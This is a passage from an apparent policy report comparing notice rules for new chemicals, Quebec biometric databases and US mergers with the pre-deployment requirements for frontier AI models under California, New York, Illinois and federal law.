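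The two sides disagree about whether the delays come from the law or from a shortage of staff. Engler said that resources were not the cause, because the number of findings had not changed much after the EPA's budget rose in fiscal 2023. But the table attached to the testimony shows 96 findings in 2022, 101 in 2023, 144 in 2024 and 89 in 2025, which looks like a delayed improvement that didn't last. Fees pay for only about a quarter of the new chemicals programme, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act* (2026), so the speed of reviews depends mostly on how much money Congress provides.

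In December 2024, the EPA adopted rules that spell out how much detail a notice needs, so that reviewers don't have to redo an assessment when more information arrives late. The same rules bar PFAS, a group of long-lasting synthetic chemicals, from the low-volume exemption. The EPA expected this to turn about 12 exemption applications a year into full premanufacture notices. It therefore assumed that none of those companies would abandon the chemical or switch to another one, which are the responses that would show whether the rule changes what companies make.

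By June 2026 the new rules had done little to reduce the backlog, which stood at 571 submissions, including exemptions, down from 584 in January (Beveridge & Diamond, *TSCA Mid Year Update*, 2026). In August more than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law (SEJ, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026). The EPA's authority to charge fees was due to expire on 30 September, but a temporary spending law signed on 2 September extended it (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). That removed the deadline that had been pushing Congress towards a wider deal. The November elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers (Aidala, *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, 2026), which probably makes a return to anything like the old default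 less likely.

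## Declarations of biometric databases in Quebec

Quebec's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, can prohibit any biometric database that a company declares to it. It received 173 declarations between April 2024 and February 2026 and seems to have used that power once, against Metro's facial recognition pilot. By comparison, about 13 percent of notices under the old American chemicals law ended in a restriction or a withdrawal under pressure. Even a rarely used power might change what companies build, because they fear a prohibition or because officials informally get them to make changes.

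### What companies have to declare

The Metro decision of the Commission d'accès à l'information (2025) sets out the two sections of Quebec's information technology law that impose the duties. Section 44 covers identity checks. An organisation can't require people to verify or confirm their identity by biometrics unless it has told the Commission beforehand and each person has expressly consented. It must use as few measurements as it can and may not capture them without the person's knowledge. It must destroy them once it no longer has a reason to check that person's identity.

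Section 45 requires an organisation to declare a biometric database promptly, and at least 60 days before putting it into service. The Commission can then set conditions on how the organisation builds, uses, shares and keeps the database. If the database breaches the Commission's orders or "otherwise" infringes privacy, the Commission can also suspend the project, prohibit it or order the organisation to destroy the data. The word "otherwise" allows the Commission to act against a database that infringes privacy even if it has broken none of the Commission's orders.

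Suppose a gym wants members to open the door with a fingerprint. It has to notify the Commission under section 44, get each member's consent and offer another way in to those who refuse. If it keeps the prints on a central server, it also has to wait 60 days. If it stores each print only on the member's own card, it might not have a database, and could then start as soon as it had given notice. Cards are also safer, because a thief who broke into the gym's server would find no fingerprints. The waiting period may therefore lead some companies to choose a safer design even if no official objects.

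Both duties took their present form on 22 September 2022, under a privacy reform known as Law 25. Companies already had to declare a biometric database before creating it, and the reform added a minimum waiting period. It also added a duty to notify the Commission to section 44, which already required consent. The Commission had the power to prohibit databases before the reform.

### Many declarations, few orders

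The number of declarations rose from about 34 in 2021–22 to 124 in 2023–24. It then fell to 104 in 2024–25, of which 99 came from the private sector, according to the Commission d'accès à l'information's *Rapport annuel d'activités et de gestion 2024-2025* (2025). The report's figure of a 206 percent rise over three years is correct but doesn't show the drop in the last year. The fall has continued. The Commission's *Étude des crédits 2026-2027* (2026), a set of answers to budget questions from Quebec's legislature, gives 69 declarations for the first eleven months of 2025–26, a rate of about 75 a year.

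Part of the rise must come from the wider duty, because the totals now include identification systems that have no database. Companies may also have caught up on old filings while adjusting to the rest of Law 25. Reports of data breaches and research agreements sent to the Commission d'accès à l'information grew even faster over the same years. Companies are also using biometrics more, according to the Commission's five-yearly report on privacy and access law, *Transparence et vie privée* (2026). The totals don't show how much each cause contributed, so the rise is not evidence that companies became more willing to obey the rule.

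The later fall in declarations is just as hard to interpret. A company normally declares a system once, so a burst of late filings would produce a peak and then a decline. Companies might also have dropped projects, or stopped declaring them, after seeing the Commission rule against others. If the rulings deterred companies, declarations should have fallen most for the kinds of system the Commission rejected. In 2025–26, about 80 percent of declared systems checked people's identity remotely, 10 percent recorded working hours and 6 percent controlled access to buildings. A similar breakdown for 2023–24 would show whether the last two groups had shrunk.

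By early 2025 the Commission had issued about ten decisions on biometrics, and it had accepted the company's use in only one. But it closes most files without a decision, so these cases don't show how often it objects to a system. In 2024–25 it completed the processing of 100 declarations, while its whole oversight section issued a combined total of four decisions and formal notices of possible orders, across all subjects. The Transcontinental and Metro cases produced two decisions and two notices that year, so they may account for all four. In 2025–26 the Commission made no orders under section 45.

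Informal contact is far more common. The Commission d'accès à l'information told legislators that it gave written or oral guidance to about 60 of the 69 organisations that filed in the first eleven months of 2025–26. That is a high rate of review for a notice rule, and it shows that the declarations are read. The Commission checks them for consent and security before deciding whether to investigate. But it gives no figures on how many organisations changed anything after hearing from it, and its term for this guidance, *sensibilisation*, covers anything from a reminder of the law to specific advice about a design.

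Formal prohibitions alone would be a weak deterrent for most companies. In the model described earlier, a company that files chooses the safer design only if the expected cost of an objection exceeds the extra profit from the riskier one. If every declaration had the same 1-in-173 chance of a prohibition, a prohibition would have to cost the company more than 173 times that profit. But the odds vary a great deal. A bank that compares consenting customers' selfies with their identity cards has little to fear from the Metro decision, but that decision counts directly against another supermarket chain that wants to scan every shopper.

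The 2025–26 figures are consistent with retailers having been deterred from building watch lists of suspected shoplifters. Such a system would probably be declared under a purpose other than remote identity checks, working hours or access control, and only about 4 percent of declared systems, or roughly three, had such a purpose. But other retailers may be waiting for the outcome of Metro's appeal, and there may never have been many such projects.

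### Systems nobody declared

The Commission publishes no estimate of how many biometric systems companies have failed to declare. When legislators asked how many businesses had met their obligations under Law 25, it replied only that all 1,024,273 businesses in Quebec were subject to the law. If one in a thousand had a biometric system it should have declared, there would be about 1,000 such systems, compared with 331 declarations in the four years for which totals are given above. If one in five thousand did, there would be about 200, fewer than the number declared.

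A company that doesn't declare also runs little risk of getting caught. The Commission d'accès à l'information had four full-time investigators for all of privacy law in 2025–26. They carried out ten administrative investigations, seven of which began with a complaint. The Commission imposed no fines or other financial penalties that year. Employees who clock in with a fingerprint know the system exists and can complain about it, but shoppers may not notice a camera that measures their faces.

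One of the three investigations that the Commission began on its own initiative concerned a biometric system for identifying people on a list. The investigation ended with a letter reminding the organisation of the law. The Commission doesn't name the organisation or indicate whether the organisation had declared the system.

To measure compliance, the Commission could ask suppliers of biometric time clocks and facial recognition software for lists of their Quebec customers and compare these with the declarations. This would work better for purchased systems than for systems that companies build themselves.

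### Transcontinental's printing plant

In the autumn of 2020, the printing company Transcontinental installed facial recognition at the entrances of a plant in Beauceville, south of Quebec City. It did this to limit the spread of COVID-19, so that employees could enter without touching anything. The device also took their temperature. Each employee signed a consent form and was photographed, and the software converted the photograph into a code. The door unlocked when the camera recognised an employee with access.

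According to the decision of the Commission d'accès à l'information (2024), the company created the database on 1 September and planned to activate it on 23 September. The Commission received the declaration on 2 October. The law then in force required the company to declare the database before creating it, so the declaration was at least a month late. In its decision, the Commission didn't comment on the delay.

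Transcontinental answered the Commission's questions in February, March and September 2021. In June 2023 the company reported that it had stopped taking temperatures in October 2022 and had deleted the readings, but was still using facial recognition to control access. On 20 June 2024 the Commission warned that it might order the company to stop using it. Transcontinental didn't respond. On 4 September 2024 the Commission gave the company 90 days to stop using the system and destroy the codes made from employees' faces.

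The employees' consent didn't help Transcontinental, because a company in Quebec may collect only the personal information it needs, even from people who agree to give more. Transcontinental said people could lend or copy access cards, but it gave no example of this happening at the plant. It also said it wanted to meet the security standards of a US customs programme against terrorism. The Commission replied that the programme was voluntary and that the programme's guidance listed badges, key cards and door codes as alternatives to biometrics. The Commission also found no reason why a printing plant would need unusually tight security.

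The system ran for about four years after the declaration. If the 60-day rule had existed in 2020 and the wait had started when the Commission received the declaration, the wait would have ended on 1 December, two months before the earliest answers the decision cites and almost four years before the order. A waiting period therefore protects people only if officials can review the case in that time, or at least identify when they should ask the company to hold off.

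The declaration probably still mattered, because without it the Commission might never have learned about a door camera at a plant in a small town. But the Commission's order relied on the general privacy law for businesses, not on section 45, so it could have made the same order if it had learned of the system from a complaint. In this case the notice gave the Commission a lead for ordinary enforcement. The notice doesn't seem to have changed the design. The company did give up the temperature function, but long after the declaration and well before the Commission threatened an order.

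### Metro's pilot

The Commission moved much faster with Metro. It opened an investigation 26 days after receiving the declaration, and its investigator finished a preliminary report on 18 October 2024. On 1 November, four days before the waiting period ended, the Commission warned Metro that it might prohibit the database. The new deadline may have hurried officials, but the projects were also very different. Transcontinental's system covered the staff of one plant, all of whom had signed a form, whereas Metro planned to scan everyone who entered the stores in its pilot.

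Metro planned to test two systems. One would measure 56 points on a face, such as the distance between the eyes, and the other would use AI to produce a mathematical signature. The pilot was small for a company with 999 food stores and 639 pharmacies in Quebec and Ontario, but the law firm Osler noted that it could have led to a wider rollout.

The main dispute was whether section 44 applied, as Torys' *Québec's Commission de l'accès à l'information adopts a broad and liberal interpretation* (2025) explains. Metro argued that the section covers verifying or confirming someone's identity, and that picking a known face out of a crowd is neither. It also argued that its system would capture nothing when comparing two faces, because it would already have captured both. Finally, it claimed that privacy law allowed it to reuse security footage to prevent fraud without asking for consent again.

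The Commission d'accès à l'information rejected all three arguments. It held that searching for one face among many counts as verifying identity, while matching a face to a single stored record counts as confirming it. It refused to look at each technical step separately, since the law would then not cover fingerprint locks either. It also treated measuring a face as a separate collection of data from filming it. Because nobody could enter the stores without a scan, Metro was in effect requiring people to be scanned.

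Metro's legal position probably explains why it left the consent question blank on the declaration form. Its representative told the investigator that getting express consent from suspected shoplifters would be impossible, which is hard to dispute. So if the Commission is right about section 44, Metro could only have dropped the project, because redesigning the system wouldn't have fixed the problem. The declaration affected when the Commission found out about the project. Notice rules are more likely to produce redesign when a product has a lawful version that the company would still want to launch.

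The Commission then examined whether Metro needed the data, the test that Transcontinental had failed. Metro estimated its losses from external theft at about C$30 million in 2024 and supplied incident logs, as National Law Review reports. It also showed that it had tried less intrusive measures first. On 1 April 2026 the Commission accepted that the collection was necessary, although it found the evidence of accuracy thin. One supplier admitted he had "no idea" how the software turned a face into a signature, because he only resold it. Another couldn't give error rates. The Commission's questioning revealed these gaps, so preparing the declaration had evidently not led Metro to find suppliers who could explain their products.

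Gowling WLG describes this review as exceptional because Metro had not yet launched the project. The Commission could carry it out only because it had heard about the pilot in time and Metro had agreed to wait. Metro's promise covered the whole investigation, so keeping it would have delayed the pilot by almost 17 months even without the February 2025 prohibition. If Metro wins its appeal against that prohibition in the Court of Québec, the Commission will have delayed a lawful pilot.

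### Which limits came from the review

The February 2025 decision, which describes the original filing, says only that Metro planned a pilot in "certain" stores. It mentions none of the three limits that the Commission credited to Metro in April 2026.

| Feature | February 2025 decision | Account of the April 2026 decision | When Metro probably adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot in selected stores | Part of the declaration, with no number | Ten named stores | The pilot before filing; the number unclear |
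| No templates kept without a match | Not mentioned | Metro "agreed" to this | During the review |
| Eighteen months' retention | Not mentioned | Metro set this maximum | Unclear |
| Reports every six months for two years | Not mentioned | A condition set by the Commission | Imposed in April 2026 |

The difference between the two decisions suggests that Metro added the limits while it was under investigation, but doesn't prove it. The first decision dealt only with consent, so the Commission had no reason to discuss how long Metro would keep the data. Metro had also sent a protocol for building and using the database with its letter of 5 September 2024, which may already have contained a retention period. The evidence is a little stronger for the templates, because "agreed" suggests that someone had asked. Anyone who obtained the September protocol could settle the question by comparing it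 with the version that the Commission reviewed in 2026.

The clearest effect of the review is the six-monthly reports, which must cover false matches and bias in the algorithms. The Commission can revisit its conclusion if the systems perform badly. For now, the reports are a condition of a project that Metro may not start.

### What the Commission wants to change

In its five-yearly report, the Commission d'accès à l'information recommends moving the rules on biometrics into Quebec's general privacy laws, because keeping them in a separate law makes them less coherent and less clear. The change might lead more companies to declare their systems if they currently fail to do so because they don't know the rules, but it would not sway companies that expect never to get caught.

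In the report, the Commission is also sceptical of procedural duties in general, such as documenting a project, giving notice or assessing its risks. It writes that they can burden fairly harmless projects while allowing risky ones to go ahead as long as the company follows the procedure. It suggests considering explicit bans on some uses of personal data, and controls on technologies before they reach the market, modelled on product safety law. Such controls could bring Quebec closer to an approval rule, although the Commission has not proposed one for biometric databases. A legislative committee will study the report and hear from interested groups, according to a press release from the Commission d'accès à l'information (2026).

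## What happened when some mergers no longer had to be notified

Quebec's regulator has no count of undeclared biometric systems, so the effect of its rule is hard to measure. American merger law allows a better test, because commercial databases record mergers whether or not anyone notifies the government. In February 2001, the US stopped requiring notice of well over a thousand mergers a year but did not change which mergers were legal. Investigations of the newly exempt mergers nearly ceased, and companies bought more businesses in their own industries than they otherwise would have.

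### From filing to court

The US merger notification rule described earlier comes from the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. Until then, companies often completed mergers before the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ) had time to study them, and the government struggled to undo the deals afterwards. For example, when El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival in a market, the government's challenge lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times (Stapp, 2019, *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*).

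If an agency wants more documents during the 30-day wait, it issues a "second request". Once the companies have complied, it has another 30 days, after which it must go to court or let the merger proceed. On 2 December 2026, for example, the FTC and several states sued to stop Cintas from buying UniFirst for $5.5 billion. Robinson (2026) reports in *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* that both companies had certified two months earlier that they had complied with their second requests.

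Very few filings lead to a challenge. Companies reported 2,006 deals in the year to September 2025, according to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, and the agencies issued 41 requests for further information, known as second requests. They took enforcement action against 18 deals, 16 of which companies had reported. Five of the 18 led to litigation, and in the other 13 the companies settled, restructured the deal or abandoned it. Alimentation Couche-Tard, for instance, had to change a $1.57 billion purchase after filing, giving up 35 petrol stations to complete it. The counts leave out mergers that companies never proposed because they expected a challenge.

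### The 2001 exemption

The amendments that took effect in 2001 raised the main threshold for notification from $15 million to $50 million in deal value. Companies reported 4,926 deals in fiscal 2000 and 1,014 in fiscal 2003, and the FTC and DOJ attributed much of the drop to the amendments.

The economist Thomas Wollmann studied the effect of notification by comparing mergers that this change exempted with mergers large enough to need notice throughout (*Stealth Consolidation*, 2019). The data covered more than 57,000 mergers between 1994 and 2011. The yearly averages below come from Wollmann's *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018), which leaves out 2001.

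| Yearly average | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly exempt mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 |
| Investigations of them | 160 | 12 |
| Never-exempt mergers | 1,536 | 1,271 |
| Investigations of them | 286 | 250 |

The chance of an investigation fell from about 1 in 13 to about 1 in 130 for newly exempt mergers, even though the agencies could still act against them. It stayed at nearly 1 in 5 for larger mergers. The 1 in 130 figure is approximate because Wollmann had only the DOJ's count of such investigations and doubled it to allow for the FTC, but the fall would be steep even if the estimate were far off.

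To find out whether companies responded, Wollmann compared mergers within one industry with all others. The burden of filing and waiting is about the same for both kinds, but officials are much more likely to object when a company buys a competitor. If companies had responded only to the lighter paperwork, both kinds of merger should have changed similarly. Similarly, in the incentive model described earlier, only a difference in the risk of an objection affects the choice between a riskier and a safer option.

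In one version of the analysis, Wollmann excluded mergers worth more than $150 million so that the two groups were closer in size. Among newly exempt mergers, those within an industry rose by about 20 percent relative to those between industries. Among never-exempt mergers, they fell by just under 1 percent on the same measure. The difference between these two changes gives an estimated effect of about 21 percent. Leaving out the software industry, which accounted for many of the exempt same-industry deals, gives about 25 percent.

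These are increases over what would otherwise have happened, during a period when the total number of newly exempt mergers fell by a quarter. Wollmann also estimates that there were 324 extra same-industry mergers a year, which is probably too high. That estimate compares changes in the number of mergers, and there were about twice as many newly exempt mergers between industries as within them. A slump that cut both kinds by the same percentage would remove about twice as many mergers between industries, and the smaller drop in same-industry mergers would look like an effect of the amendments. The comparison with larger mergers corrects for only part of this bias.

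Companies made an average of about 570 newly exempt same-industry mergers a year, so an effect of 21 to 25 percent implies roughly 100 to 115 extra mergers a year. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) reports that the change concentrated more than $50 billion of output over ten years. That figure relies on the higher count of extra mergers and would be about two-thirds smaller with the lower count given here.

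Even 100 extra mergers a year is far more than the agencies had been blocking. They blocked an average of 13 mergers of all sizes a year before the change and 9 a year after it. Companies must therefore have attempted most of the extra mergers only because they no longer had to give notice. The earlier sections contain few convincing examples of a notice rule changing plans before anyone filed. The merger figures are much stronger evidence that this happens, although they show the rule deterring mergers rather than improving a product's design.

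### Whether the extra mergers did harm

Stapp accepted that changing the threshold increased merger activity but objected to calling the increase harmful. One problem is that an industry code covers far more than a single market. Two funeral homes a thousand miles apart have the same code but don't compete for customers. Stapp cited a comparison of industry codes with the markets affected by price-fixing cartels. In 16 of 19 cases where the code had seemed a good fit, the industry was still at least ten times the size of the affected market.

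This misclassification would usually make a deterrent effect look smaller, because it mixes harmless mergers with the ones officials care about. It is a more serious problem for conclusions about harm, because companies may have used the exemption to make deals that benefited customers but that they feared officials would wrongly challenge. Wollmann acknowledged that the study could not weigh the harm from the extra mergers against the benefits of the exemption.

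Another possibility is that small companies had some other reason to buy competitors after 2001. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* compares industries that were more and less exposed to the amendments over the following two decades, and also finds a shift towards same-industry deals and companies that make repeated acquisitions. The pattern differed sharply between goods industries, including manufacturing, and services, so the average effect may be a poor guide to any particular industry.

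Recorded acquisitions also shifted towards larger deals, although the exemption was for smaller ones. Secrecy may be part of the reason, because the deals left in the price data will look larger if small exempt ones drop out. *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, a 2023 follow-up by Wollmann, reports that lawyers warn clients that announcing an exempt merger can bring it to the agencies' attention. By the end of the period studied, mergers with undisclosed prices had risen by nearly 50 percent relative to those with published prices.

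The original study had to leave out mergers with undisclosed prices, which make up about 60 percent of the total. When Wollmann examined 73,685 of these mergers, those within the same industry again rose relative to the others after 2001. Some would have needed notice under either threshold, but most of those whose price he could infer from the buyer's accounts were roughly in the range that the amendments had exempted. The original estimate therefore missed many of the mergers that the change affected.

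### Dialysis clinics

Kidney dialysis avoids the problem with industry codes, because patients need treatment several times a week and so use clinics near their homes. A local market might consist of two clinics, each worth only $3 million to $5 million. For most of the years that Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* covers, a company could buy a rival chain of a dozen clinics without having to notify anyone.

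Wollmann followed about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017, around half of which the companies had to report. He used patient numbers to calculate how much each purchase would concentrate its local market, so that he could compare reported and exempt purchases that posed a similar threat to competition. When a reported purchase would have left a market highly concentrated, the FTC made the companies sell clinics up to about 90 percent of the time. For exempt purchases the rate was close to zero, even when the buyer gained a monopoly.

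Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, sets most dialysis prices, so clinics compete mainly on quality. After exempt purchases that greatly increased concentration, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points, from 86 percent, and their hospitalisation rate rose by 4 points, from 64 percent. Both rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were, had been stable before the purchases, so it is less likely that buyers were choosing clinics already in decline.

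Wollmann estimated that requiring notice of every dialysis purchase would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the government $10 million. The calculation assumes that the FTC would have treated the exempt purchases as strictly as it treated the reported ones, and it leaves out what companies would have spent on filing. Including filing costs can't change the conclusion by much, because even if each of the roughly 2,000 exempt changes had needed a $100,000 filing of its own, companies would have spent $200 million.

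The evidence from other health care mergers is less clear. Prices rose on average after hospital mergers, with no detectable difference between reported and unreported deals.

Dialysis is probably close to the best case for a notice rule. Officials could predict the harm from patient numbers before a purchase closed, the law already prohibited mergers that substantially reduce competition, and the FTC usually got its way when it objected. The same notice could have much less effect where officials don't know which features of a new product are dangerous, or have no legal standard to apply. The 2001 amendments also removed the notice and the waiting period together, so this evidence can't separate the value of finding out about a merger from the value of finding out before it closes.

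A merger is also a simpler choice than a technical design. Two companies either combine or stay separate, perhaps after selling some stores or clinics, whereas engineers can alter a product in many ways that a notice might not describe. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* (Aggarwal and Baxamusa, 2025), a study of purchases of publicly traded companies, provides the closest evidence on what companies go on to develop. After mergers too small to report, buyers and their competitors spent less on research and obtained fewer and less valuable patents than after reported ones. The size of the companies involved may explain part of that difference. Even if the exemption caused the difference, it did so by changing how much companies competed, since nobody was reviewing their designs.

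### Deals just below the threshold

Some companies avoid notice by adjusting the price of a merger. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023) found about 40 percent more deals just below the thresholds that trigger a review than the pattern of deal sizes elsewhere suggested. Contracts for these deals tended to leave more room to negotiate or assign a low value. If the threshold is $100 million, for example, a buyer might offer $95 million now and a bonus if sales grow, instead of $105 million now.

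This clustering shows that companies care about staying below the threshold, but they could be avoiding either the cost of filing or the attention of officials. The companies' later results suggest that attention was at least part of the reason. After these deals, profit margins and product prices rose for both the buyers and their competitors, as they would if the deals had weakened competition. Clustering can't show how many mergers happened only because of the exemption, since without it some of the 40 extra deals would have gone ahead at a higher price and with a notice.

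Wollmann had decided against looking for clusters of deals near the threshold, partly because people like round numbers. The data contained 293 deals at exactly $50 million and no more than ten in any of the narrow price bands he checked on either side. Since 2005, the agencies have adjusted the threshold for economic growth, to figures such as the $126.4 million that applied from February 2025. Few buyers would choose that price by chance, so a cluster just below it is easier to interpret.

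Wollmann also pointed out that the Act forbids companies to manipulate a deal's value to avoid notice. Kepler and colleagues' results suggest that many do so anyway, or at least choose a low value within the range that an honest valuation allows. Companies can bring a deal below the threshold this way without changing anything about the combined business. Some AI laws use thresholds based on computing power or revenue, and developers may make similar adjustments to stay below them.

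The agencies can catch companies that fail to file more easily than regulators can in most of the regimes described earlier, because they watch the business press and hear from competitors, customers and suppliers. The maximum penalty in 2025 was $53,088 for each day of a violation, or about $19 million a year, but officials generally don't seek penalties from first-time offenders who missed a filing by mistake and correct it promptly. Companies made 31 late filings to correct such failures in fiscal 2025.

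A filed notice may not be honest. The DOJ accused the private equity firm KKR of making incomplete or inaccurate filings for at least 16 deals in 2021 and 2022, according to *KKR Agreed a Record $250 Million Civil Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026). It alleges, among other things, that KKR altered some documents, left others out and, for at least two deals, didn't file at all. KKR disputes the DOJ's account but agreed in August 2026 to pay $250 million, more than 20 times the previous record. KKR says outside law firms would reimburse it. If they do, the penalty would give those firms more reason to be careful than it gives KKR. The settlement still needs a judge's approval, and Robinson reports a court deadline of 22 December.

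### The longer form of 2025

The agencies also introduced a new form, which took effect on 10 February 2025 and asked companies for more detail about the deal, their ownership and the markets in which they compete. The FTC estimated that the form more than tripled the time and expense of filing, according to National Law Review's *District Court Vacates Rule Substantially Revising HSR Premerger Notification Form* (2026).

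Companies seem to have hurried to file before the longer form took effect. They reported 213 deals in February 2025 and 75 in March, compared with 139 and 123 in the same months of 2024. But the totals for January to April were almost the same, at 571 in 2025 and 584 in 2024, so the new form probably affected the timing of filings more than companies' decisions to go ahead with deals. In October and November 2025, with the longer form still in force, companies reported 442 deals by the FTC's preliminary count, up from 409 a year earlier. Notices for new American chemicals fell by half when the fee rose, but a few extra weeks of lawyers' time matter much less to a company spending over $126 million on a deal than to one launching a niche chemical.

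It is harder to tell whether the extra information helped officials. They issued second requests for 2.1 percent of eligible deals in fiscal 2025, down from 3.0 percent in fiscal 2024. Fuller notices might have contributed to the drop by answering officials' questions sooner, but the rate was also 2.1 percent or lower in each fiscal year from 2021 through 2023, when the old form was in use.

On 12 February 2026, a federal court in Texas struck down the new form because the FTC had not shown that the additional information it required was "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether mergers were legal. Companies went back to the old form, though they may still use the new one. The FTC appealed, then obtained a pause in the case until 31 December 2026 while it considered public comments, according to National Law Review. The lawyer Steven Cernak reports that the agencies aimed to propose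 a replacement by the end of the year. They have also asked which mergers companies should have to report, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

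## What AI laws and frameworks require before deployment

A company that wants to buy a competitor for $1 billion has to notify two federal agencies and then normally wait a month. No American law in force in December 2026 requires a company to do the same before releasing an AI model. California requires the developer to publish a report by launch day, New York will do so from January 2027, and the federal government invites developers to share their models early. The EU and China require more. Developers of the largest models have to notify the European Commission, and Chinese officials test a chatbot before the public can use it.

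### California's report and its quarterly summaries

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to any "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer's transparency report can be very short. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use, along with the developer's website and a way to contact the developer.

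Companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, which the law calls "large frontier developers", must also include in the report summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their own safety policies. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document that AI companies often release alongside a model. They publish the report on their own websites and don't have to send it to the state.

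The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers only the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime with little human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A model that gave bad medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, would fall outside the definition.

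California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Staff often use a model before its release, so these summaries could give officials early warning of a launch, but the law doesn't require developers to send one before a launch. For example, if employees start using a new model on 10 January and the company releases it on 20 March, a summary sent on its due date of 31 March would arrive eleven days after the release.

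SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to delay a model. The office reviews reports of critical safety incidents, which developers must normally send within 15 days of discovering the incident, and it can pass those reports to other parts of government. The Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only against large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue has to publish a report, but it faces no penalty under this part of the law if it doesn't. Even for the smallest company subject to the penalty, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

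SB 53 requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. This framework is the part of the law most likely to restrict a release. If it rules out releasing a model with certain capabilities until the developer has certain safeguards, releasing the model without them breaks the law. But the developer can change its framework, and has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could relax a commitment, release the model the next day and explain the change weeks later. The report it publishes with the release would still have to describe what it had done to follow the framework, and the law forbids misleading statements about that.

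*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for future rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. The checking looks like the weaker part, because the state receives summaries and companies can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted material for five years.

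### New York and Illinois from January 2027

New York's RAISE Act requires almost the same report as California's law, and again the developer publishes it without filing it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' reports and frameworks as identical. The frameworks differ slightly, though, because the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, wording that California's law doesn't use.

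Before launching a model in New York, a large developer must also have filed the company statement described earlier and paid its share of the costs of the new state office that receives it. The statement lasts two years unless the ownership of the model or other details change. A developer that filed in January 2027 could therefore release five models by the end of 2028 without telling the office about any of them in advance.

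A company that doesn't file its statement can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. That is $365,000 a year, compared with about $19 million for failing to report a merger. The section contains no procedure for rejecting a statement because a model looks dangerous. It requires companies to supply "all the information required by the office", and the office can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The office might use that power to ask about particular models, although a developer could reply that the statement was meant to cover the company, not its models.

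On most other points New York is slightly stricter than California. The office must agree to any schedule for internal-use summaries other than quarterly. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. Penalties for violating the main duties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but here too they apply only to large developers.

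Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 and which will take effect on 1 January 2027 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Large developers will have to send summaries of internal-use risk assessments to the state's emergency management agency. They will also have to report critical safety incidents to that agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours, or 24 if someone's life is in imminent danger (Illinois Senate GOP, 2026, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*). They must also file a disclosure statement with their main contacts and places of business, and pay fees to help fund the law's administration. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* describes both requirements as late amendments. As in New York, the disclosure statement covers the company, not the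 model.

Lawyers disagree about when Illinois will start to require a transparency report on each new model. American Legal Blogger says the reports and the audits both start in January 2028. WSGR Data Advisor and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) list only the safety frameworks and audits as starting later, which would make the reports due from 2027. The difference may not matter much in practice, because a developer that releases a model nationwide will already have published a report for California.

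The Illinois law is the first of the state laws to require audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied. Because the audits are annual, a model could be on the market for months before anyone outside the company examines how it was released. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and the penalties are the same size as New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

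### The federal government's voluntary review

The federal government briefly required some AI companies to report on their models before deployment. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report on their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and how it performed in safety tests. They had to report once they were developing or planning to develop such a model, so officials could learn of it well before its release. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

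Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary process. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to build a classified set of tests for AI models' hacking abilities and to design a framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the tests to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers could ask whether their model was covered and, if so, give the government access to it.

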